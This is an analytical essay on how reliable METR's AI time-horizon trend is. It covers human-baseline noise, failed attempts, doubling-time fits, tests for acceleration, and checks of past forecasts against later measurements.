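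These figures are rough, because SIMEX extrapolates from data with extra noise to data with none, and the simulated horizons varied widely. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from no change to an increase of 150%. For the leading models, Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. All the corrected values for the full suite also lie inside METR's published interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours.

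A cut from 12 hours to 7.6 is about two thirds of a doubling, or four and a half months of progress at the original doubling time of 212 days. The correction had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so if it is right, METR's chart slightly exaggerates only the most recent growth.

### Failed attempts and the November 2026 reanalysis

Besides random noise, the times may be wrong because METR leaves out failed attempts, which were common. Kwa and colleagues give two totals for the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 558 and about 460, so between 38% and 49% did not count as successes. They dropped the failures because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise.

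Leaving out unfinished attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in three and five hours and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 3.9 hours. If the third person would have needed at least eight hours, the mean for all three is at least 4.9. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can include the third attempt as "more than eight hours", though an attempt abandoned after ten minutes would add almost no information.

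The fullest reanalysis is *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on 29 November 2026 by ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous LessWrong author. It estimates how uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons and the doubling time, accounting for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts, and estimated times for tasks that nobody completed.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
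| Include uncertainty in human times | Horizons' confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

The 14% is much smaller than the enormous intervals Witkin predicted, but it covers only random error, not bias in the choice of people. The factor of 2.3 suggests how large the effect of such a bias could be. It is close to the noise Barry measured, where one standard deviation for a single attempt is a factor of 2.2. An error of that size in every human time would shift the date at which models reach any given horizon by about eight months, again assuming 212 days per doubling.

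Counting failures raises horizons, while Barry's noise correction lowers them for the newest models. If one could simply multiply the two corrections, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would be roughly 10 to 11 hours, close to the published 12. Nobody has made both corrections in a single fit, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

A more radical approach uses people's failures to compare their success rates with those of models. In METR's data, people's success curve falls to 22% at 16 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online post, therefore measures the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. The measure depends heavily on why people failed. Kwa and colleagues calculated that METR's contractors had a 50% horizon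 of only about 1.5 hours, although METR would pay them for up to eight hours per task. They attribute much of this gap to the pay scheme. If contractors gave up on long tasks because other tasks paid better, models will appear to overtake them too early.

### Errors that could change the slope

The doubling time is stable in these tests because most of the errors either average out across tasks or affect tasks of all lengths about equally. An error that grows or shrinks with task length could change the doubling time.

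ErnestScribbler worries most that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose the leading models take 42 months to go from a 15-minute horizon to a 16-hour one, which is six doublings of seven months each. If the people timed on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those timed on the short ones, an engineer as skilled as the short-task group would need 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks. The models would then have made seven doublings of six months each. Dropping failed attempts has a similar effect, because only the strongest people's times remain in the average for the hardest tasks. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that their longest times are too short and that they may be underestimating the pace of improvement.

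Witkin expects the opposite, because specialists might do the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors, who sometimes worked outside their field, but have little room to be quicker on very short tasks. If specialists needed eight hours for the 16-hour tasks and still needed 15 minutes for the short ones, the models' time horizon would have doubled only five times, once every 8.4 months.

A twofold error at one end changes the doubling time by only a seventh or a fifth in these examples, because the horizon grows 64-fold. The same error has a larger effect over a shorter stretch. If the whole error arose as the horizon grew from four to 16 hours, which takes 14 months at the same pace, the doubling time there would be 4.7 months in the first case and 14 in the second. Errors in the longest times therefore cast more doubt on the recent speed-up than on the trend since 2019.

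Errors in human times have already distorted one slope. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which annotators had guessed the human times. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They attribute the gap to the annotators, who underestimated the times for the easiest problems most and so made the weaker models' horizons too short. In a comment published by Transformer, Witkin argues that similar trends in METR's later study of other fields are not independent support, because many of its horizons also depend on annotators' guesses.

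To find out whether stronger people got the harder tasks, researchers would need a record of every human attempt, including failures, with an anonymous code for the person, the time spent and the reason for stopping. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to test this. With such records, an analyst could estimate each person's speed and each task's length together, much as an item-response model separates ability from difficulty. Four tasks per person give only a rough estimate of that person's speed, but 140 people may be enough to show whether average speed rises with task length. The comparison works only if some of the people who did long tasks also did short ones, which a new experiment could ensure by assigning people to tasks at random. Testing Witkin's version of the problem would require times from specialists and generalists on the same long tasks, starting with those that now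 have only an estimate.

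## Fitting a doubling time to model release dates

In March 2025, METR fitted a trend line to the time horizons of successive models and estimated a doubling time of about seven months. By November 2026, its estimate was about 3.6 months. Faster progress by newer models explains only part of the change, because METR also changed its tasks and some of its later estimates leave out the slower early years.

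### New models, new tasks and a later start

The effect of new models is easiest to see on the original 170 tasks, where they shortened the doubling time by only 16 days. The first version of METR's paper gave a doubling time of 212 days, and the later version by Kwa and colleagues, which includes OpenAI's o3, gave 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). With models up to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it was 196 days.

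A line that begins in 2019 changes slowly because GPT-2 and GPT-3 hold down its early end. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it also published doubling times for lines that start later:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

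On the old tasks, starting the line in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109, without any new model or task. For models since 2023, switching to the new tasks cuts it from 165 days to 131, or about 26% more doublings per year. The long-run figure stayed at 196 days partly because both long-run lines use the same old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not run on the new tasks.

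The new tasks made the line steeper by lowering older models' horizons and raising newer ones'. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released about 32 months apart, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 289 minutes on the old tasks (5.7 doublings) and from 3.5 to 320 minutes on the new ones (6.5 doublings). The doubling time between these two models therefore fell by 12%, from 5.6 months to 5.0. The fitted line's doubling time fell by 21%, partly because METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models, so the two lines are fitted to somewhat different sets of models.

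METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it enlarged the suite without a rigid rule for selecting tasks. It also changed the software that runs the models, but in its tests this mattered much less. The new doubling time is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is weak reassurance, because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

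The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November. They found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, so the change from 131 days to 110 again combines the effects of new models and new tasks. The 110-day figure is also almost the same as the 109 days already estimated from the original suite for models since 2024, so growth did not necessarily speed up again during 2026.

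For forecasts, the choice between these doubling times matters a great deal. Going from 27 hours to 167, one month of full-time work, takes log₂(167/27) = 2.63 doublings:

| Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date, counting from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 11.3 months | Late October 2027 |
| 7 months | 18.4 months | June 2028 |

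### Few models over a short period

The first estimate of a recent speed-up used six models from 2024 and 2025, and the paper's later version used seven. An estimate from so few models can be very imprecise. As a hypothetical example, suppose horizons double every four months and models scatter around the trend line by about half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. Six models spread evenly over one year would typically give a 95% interval of 2.6 to 9 months for the doubling time. If the doubling time were seven months instead, 12 models with the same scatter spread over six years would give an interval of 6.4 to 7.8 months. Most of the added precision comes from the longer period, because the same scatter changes the fitted slope less when the models span more time.

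Doubling times estimated from a single year of models have been unstable. For 2024 models on METR's own tasks, the estimate is 104 days in one version of METR's paper and 143 days in the other.

METR agrees that the short trends are uncertain, and Kwa and colleagues report low confidence in the 2024–2025 line because it includes so few models. To support the long-run trend, they fitted a line to the 2023–2025 results without the very short tasks and extended it backwards. This line matched the earlier models reasonably well, although it showed growth about 20% faster than the full line did.

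The bootstrap behind METR's published intervals keeps the list of models fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about which models companies happened to release. Kwa and colleagues resampled the models in a separate sensitivity analysis of their forecast. Across the sources of noise they tried, the 80% interval for the date when models reach a one-month horizon was about two years wide.

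### Counting only the record-setters

METR fits its trend to models that set a performance record when released. A model can set a record because it is better or because its measurement was too high by chance, so records tend to overstate ability. A constant overstatement raises the line without changing its slope. If METR tests more models each year, the overstatement is no longer constant and biases the slope.

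For example, suppose measurements again have a typical error of half a doubling. A single model's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest estimate among ten equally capable models will be too high by 0.77 of a doubling on average, a factor of about 1.7. If the number of models competing for each record grew from one to ten while the true horizon doubled 6.5 times in 32 months, the line would show almost 7.3 doublings, and the doubling time would appear to be 4.4 months instead of 4.9. The real effect is probably smaller, because much of the error in METR's horizons comes from the choice of tasks, which raises or lowers the estimates for competing models together.

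Very small differences can also determine which models count as records. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa writes that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best. But a trend fitted only to records excludes a model just below the frontier and gives one 10% above it the same weight as any other record.

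METR leaves out weaker models because it considers them unlikely to change the trend at the frontier. That is fair for measuring what the best available AI can do. A harder problem is that METR does not measure every strong model. It warns on its results page that the list is not a complete record, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measured horizon. Leaving out a model that would have set a record can make progress look slower, or make the next record look like a sudden jump.

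### Errors that all models share

Every model takes the same test, so an unusually hard set of tasks makes all of them look worse. These correlated errors help in estimating the slope, because the slope depends on differences between models, and an error common to all of them cancels out. In most statistical work, correlated errors are a problem because they reduce the amount of independent information.

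Suppose two models are released 32 months apart, with true horizons of 4 and 256 minutes. The horizon has doubled six times, or once every 5.3 months. If the tasks are too easy and both measurements are doubled, to 8 and 512 minutes, the doubling time is still 5.3 months. If the errors were independent, they might double the first measurement and halve the second, giving 8 and 128 minutes. That is only four doublings, so the doubling time would appear to be eight months.

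This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any one horizon. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of human times found the same contrast.

Errors in the shared tasks cancel out only if they affect weak and strong models alike. A weak model's horizon depends mostly on its results on short tasks, while a strong model's depends mostly on long ones, so changing one part of the suite can change the slope of the trend line. This happened in January 2026, when the new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's. Using the same tasks for every model therefore protects a comparison between two models with similar horizons better than it protects a trend that runs from seconds to hours.

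Refits with other success curves have answered Goel's objection that the method makes the trend exponential almost automatically. But a steady slope still doesn't necessarily mean steady progress, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long.

### Four curves with the same past

A straight line on METR's chart means a constant doubling time. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested whether the data require a straight line. Moss fitted success rates and growth over time in a single item-response model and let ability follow one of four curves. Ability rises steadily on the linear curve, so the time horizon grows exponentially. It speeds up on the quadratic curve, can speed up or slow down on the power-law curve, and levels off on the saturating curve.

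The four fitted METR's newer data about equally well. Moss compared them with a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a fit predicts each result when that result is missing from the data, and the scores differed by at most about six points. The forecasts differed much more. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals:

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
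|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Excluding the saturating curve, the average dates for reaching a one-month horizon are within ten months of each other, while those for a 125-year horizon differ by up to 31 months. The linear curve gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, but that interval assumes exponential growth. On the other curves, the doubling time changes from month to month.

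Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the earlier trend badly. Moss then refitted the curves to all the models. The scores differed even less, by about three points at most, although a single smooth curve fitted poorly around a visible bend in 2024. So the early data did not establish that the doubling time is constant.

On its results page, METR defends the exponential by citing the original paper, where an exponential fits the 2019–2025 horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. This doesn't contradict Moss, because METR's "linear" curve adds the same number of minutes to the horizon each year and so grows far more slowly than Moss's linear curve for ability. METR also rejects a levelling-off curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and notes that a curve fitted only to the early part of an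 S-shape can have almost any ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

Knowing what causes a trend might help predict changes that a fitted curve cannot. The online post *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score) used a sizable share of developers' computing power and could no longer grow faster than the total. The forecast relies on an account of how companies train models rather than on the pattern of the data points.

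One such assumption is a parameter in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. According to METR's note, changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first "automated coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050. METR adds that there is little data on the parameter's value.

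A simplified calculation shows how sensitive a forecast is to changes in the doubling time. It assumes a time horizon that starts at 27 hours, a first doubling that takes 3.6 months, and a target 13 doublings away, at about 110 years of full-time work. If every doubling takes equally long, the horizon reaches the target in 47 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 27 months, and if each takes 10% more, 88 months. After two doublings, the three cases have taken 7.2, 6.8 and 7.6 months, differences that would be too small to detect in METR's data. By the thirteenth doubling, the fastest and slowest cases are about five years apart.

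### Testing for a change of slope

To test whether growth has sped up, an analyst can compare a straight line with a line that bends at some date τ:

log₂ h = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ).

Here h is the time horizon, t is the release date and d is the change in slope after τ. If d is zero, the line is straight. The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one because it has an extra constant to adjust, so a better fit is evidence of a bend only if the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

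Suppose that 12 models have squared errors adding up to 3.0 around the straight line and 1.8 around the bent one. The standard test divides the improvement by the remaining error per degree of freedom (12 models minus three fitted constants), which gives

F = (3.0 − 1.8)/(1.8/9) = 6.0.

If growth had never changed, a value this high would occur about 4% of the time. Many researchers would call that significant.

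The 4% is correct only if the analyst chose τ before seeing the horizons. An analyst who tries ten dates and keeps the best one has ten chances to find a bend in random scatter. If the ten tests were independent, at least one would reach the 4% level by chance about a third of the time. The tests share most of their data, so the true figure is somewhere between 4% and a third. Choosing the date by eye from a chart has the same effect, but nobody can count how many dates the analyst considered.

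An analyst who searched the data for the best date to place a bend in the trend can account for that search when testing whether the bend is real. The analyst generates many artificial data sets from a single straight line, with the same release dates and scatter as the real data, finds the best bend in each, and counts how often it improves the fit at least as much as the bend in the real data did. Another option is to fix the date of the bend now and test it on models released later.

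The same caution applies to single models. Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lies above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006. That is strong evidence if they set out to test only o3. But if they would have reported any of 12 models that far above the trend, the probability of at least one such result by chance is about 7%.

### Reasoning models and the 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful public test for a change in the trend's slope. It examines four measures of progress from 2023 onward: METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

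Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a line that could bend once, at a date estimated from the data. A third used separate lines for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and all other models. The other five accelerated smoothly.

Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation to compare how well the curves predicted later models, rather than how well they fitted past data. It fitted each curve to the earliest few models, scored its predictions for later ones, added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. It chose in advance to use errors over the next six months as its main score.

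On three of the four measures, including METR's, the two separate lines did best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a change.

Epoch AI also tested the objection about record-setters. It repeated the analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with daily values that fill the gaps between records so that frequent releases do not look like faster progress. The main conclusions stayed the same.

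The split between reasoning models and others is less arbitrary than a date picked from a chart, since it follows a known change in how companies build models. But by April 2026 researchers already knew that scores had risen quickly after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, which is partly why the split was among the curves compared. Cross-validation does not remove this advantage of hindsight. A window that ends before September 2024 contains no reasoning models, so the two-line fit's lead can come only from later windows.

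Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. It therefore has better evidence for some acceleration than for a sudden break. The three measures that agree are also not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

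If written reasoning caused the faster trend, horizons should grow more slowly without it. When models had to answer another set of tasks without writing out any reasoning, the estimated doubling time was 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691. That interval includes METR's long-run figure of 196 days but not the 131 days for models since 2023. The tasks differ from METR's, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap.

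### A jump or a steeper slope at Anthropic

A more recent claim of acceleration concerns a single company, Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. The published part relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the assessment's central estimate as about 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. A steady rise on such an index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so doubling the index's slope would halve the doubling time.

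The rival explanation is a one-off jump. In spring 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier Opus family, and a larger model can score higher without any change in the pace of research. Suppose an index starts at zero and rises by one point a month for a year. In one case it then jumps by six points and keeps rising by one a month, and in the other it starts rising by two a month. Six months later, both stand at 24, and a single line drawn from just before the jump to that point has a slope of two points a month in either case. After another year, the first is at 36 and the second at 48.

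A model can include both a jump and a new slope, but with few releases after the break, the two estimates are hard to separate. A larger estimated jump accounts for more of the rise, so the estimated slope is shallower.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone would fit a jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope after it. A slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after the jump, to allow time for the new model to affect research, gave a ratio of 1.69. Allowing for a jump reduced the estimated acceleration but did not remove it.

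The choice of models matters at least as much. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the remaining ones improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points along the Mythos line. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. According to dprkay, the error bars are also wide enough that the apparent bend could be noise.

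Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR had a wide range of evidence for acceleration beyond these scores, which is missing from the public version. Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against one explanation of a steeper slope, but dprkay points out that it may not rule out a single jump from a larger model.

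The public scores make some steepening likely, but they do not determine whether the pace rose by half or doubled. Later models could help show whether Mythos brought only a jump or the slope became steeper. Their distance above the old trend line will stay about the same if there was only a jump, but will keep growing if the slope is steeper.

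## Forecasts compared with later measurements

By November 2026, several forecasts based on METR's chart were old enough to check against the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured on new, harder tasks. Most of the forecasts were about the older tasks, so a mismatch can come from the change in tasks as well as from an error in the forecast.

| Forecast | Basis | Prediction | Later measurement |
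|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Doubling every 212 days, as since 2019 | About 8 hours in November 2026 | 27 hours, new tasks |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Each doubling quicker than the last | 80% horizon of about 4 hours at the end of 2025 | 42 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
| Poll of METR staff, late 2025 | Judgement | A little over 20 hours at the end of 2026 | 27 hours, new tasks |
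| Cotra, January 2026 | Long-run trend, adjusted upwards | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | 27 hours, new tasks |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Results for Claude Opus 4.6 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | 27 hours, new tasks |

### METR's lines from March 2025

Kwa and colleagues forecast when a model would first reach a one-month horizon. Their main range begins in late 2028, so nobody can check it yet, but the trend also implies horizons for earlier dates. The next table extends two lines from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in February 2025. One doubles every 212 days and the other every four months, the latter in line with METR's estimates for 2024 models.

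| Model | 212-day line | Four-month line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7 hours | 12 hours, enlarged suite |
| Best public models, November 2026 | 8 hours | 36 hours | 27 hours, new tasks |

The first two rows are the fairest test because METR measured both models on the original tasks. By November 2025, the long-run line was too low by a factor of two. The faster line, based on a recent trend that Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in, was within 10% for both models.

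The February 2026 figure is much weaker evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of its tasks. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that paying one programmer METR's minimum rate for a 160-hour task would cost $8,000.

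For the last row, the January 2026 change of suite gives an idea of how much new tasks can matter, since it moved no model's horizon by more than a factor of 2.3. The 27 hours measured in November is about 3.5 times the long-run line's value, so new tasks could explain that gap only if their effect were larger than any seen in January. The faster line is too high by a factor of only 1.3, which a change of tasks could easily explain.

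In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed the trend in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had earlier seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours, so Greenblatt judged artificial general intelligence before 2029 substantially less likely. Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, but added that a one-time jump at o3, followed by growth near the historical rate, would also fit the data.

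The 27 hours measured in November 2026 appears to support a doubling time of 135 days over one of 210 days if the forecasts start from GPT-5's original horizon of 2.3 hours, because they then give 25.5 and 10.8 hours. But GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the enlarged suite, and forecasts from that starting point give 40 and 17 hours, with the measurement in between. METR's own November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time is better evidence for the faster rate than either of these comparisons between suites.

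### The accelerating curve in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* included a curve for 80% horizons in which each doubling takes less time than the last, reaching roughly four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon in August 2025 was 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for the previous best models. Horizons would have had to double about every six weeks for the rest of the year to meet the curve. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 42 minutes in November, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 71 minutes the following February.

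The change of task suite hardly affects this result, because the curve was more than five times too high at the end of 2025 and the new tasks caused much smaller differences.

One of the scenario's forecasters replied that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the simulation behind the curve. The simulation produced many possible paths, and the forecasters also gave some probability to plain exponential growth. Correcting an error in the simulation improved its match with past models but made its prediction for GPT-5 slightly worse. This is a reasonable defence of the simulation, but a forecast that allows so many paths is hard to contradict with a single measurement.

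The forecasters themselves have since become more critical of the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons to predict when an automated coder will arrive. The first is that it is unclear what time horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is that people strongly disagree about how much to expect the growth in time horizons to accelerate.

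The scenario's forecast of time horizons can be wrong without the whole scenario being too fast. Its forecasters once estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had expected by then. But in November 2026, Mowshowitz interpreted METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing that the acceleration of research was several months ahead of the scenario.

### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

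On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. In the METR staff poll, which had only 10 to 12 respondents per question, the odds were similar, with an average probability of 68% for more than 16 hours and 29% for more than 32.

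Seven weeks later, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative. Of the 19 tasks that took humans more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra's March forecast was about tasks like those already in METR's suite, and Cotra doubted that METR could make enough long ones to measure such a horizon. The November tasks include more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The measured 27 hours is therefore weaker support for the forecast that Cotra abandoned than it appears. Models might have a longer horizon on the old kind of task, but the old suite can't measure it because it stops at about 30 hours.

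The pace behind the March forecast looks about right. Growth from 12 hours in February to 100 at the end of December requires three doublings of about 3.5 months each, close to METR's later estimate of 3.6. The starting level is more doubtful. At 3.6 months per doubling, 12 hours in February becomes 74 by 20 November. If the true starting level was 7.6 hours, Barry's figure after correcting for noise in the human times, it becomes 47. Leaving out the public tasks as well lowers the start to 5.3 hours and the result to 32. An inflated measurement of one model could therefore explain most of the gap, but so could the harder tasks.

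The forecast in *METR Time Horizons* that growth would drop below tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027 is also unresolved. A doubling time of 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, so the drop had not appeared by November 2026.

### Other fields and tasks that need judgement

In July 2025, METR studied time horizons outside its own task suite. Horizons for programming, science questions and mathematics contests doubled every two to six months. For tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

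The speed-up since 2024 may cover fewer kinds of tasks than the long-run growth. Epoch AI suggests that progress on the WeirdML benchmark may not have accelerated because models work there without external tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that setting.

For its November update, METR added tasks that rely on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Because these are the first measurements of this weakness, they don't show how quickly models are overcoming it.

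### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can also record how often AI finishes the work their own staff give it. OpenAI published such figures on 18 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). They count a task as a success if the agent completes it without human intervention, and sort tasks by the estimated human effort. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

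| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the middle of each of the two bands converts the success rates into rough time horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve became flatter as success on the longer tasks improved. These numbers are only a guide, since each curve is fitted exactly to two points and both 80% horizons lie far outside the bands. Still, the same data can show fast or slow progress depending on the success rate an analyst chooses.

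In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that METR's chart and forecasts such as *AI 2027* greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He puts the expected 80% horizon for 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Comparing each company's internal figure with estimates for the same models reduces the ratios to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

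Much of the larger gap comes from the 26.7-hour figure in Naam's comparison. It is an 80% horizon reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, and it is almost as long as the best *50%* horizon that METR found in November. Even with a doubling every 3.6 months, Claude Opus 4.6's 71 minutes in February would grow to only 4.4 hours by September, which is 22 times OpenAI's figure and 29 times Google's.

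A gap of 20 or 30 times would still matter, but several differences between the two sets of tasks could produce it:

- OpenAI's estimates of human effort may refer to its own researchers, who would be much faster than METR's contractors. A gap of 5 to 18 times, as between the contractors and the repository maintainers, would turn 12 minutes into anything from one hour to 3.6.
- Staff choose what to delegate. OpenAI cautions that the choice may have changed between March and October, so the figures do not isolate the models' improvement.
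- Some delegated tasks may be impossible as stated, an objection that Naam also discusses. If one in five were, no model could reach 80% success at any length.
- The type of work varies. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated success at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

Selection can make progress look smaller as well as larger. When METR repeated an experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers, some participants withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw estimate.

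Naam's broader point holds despite these objections. Benchmark designers favour tasks with a clear result, and a long horizon on such tasks doesn't mean a company can hand equally long pieces of ordinary work to AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of it. OpenAI is more optimistic. Its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, since a system can do some very long tasks while failing many shorter ones.

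The claim that real-world progress is much slower is harder to support. OpenAI's success rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other within seven months. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure. "Led" means completing most of a task under supervision, so the figure can't be converted into a time horizon.

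### Does "twice as capable" mean anything?

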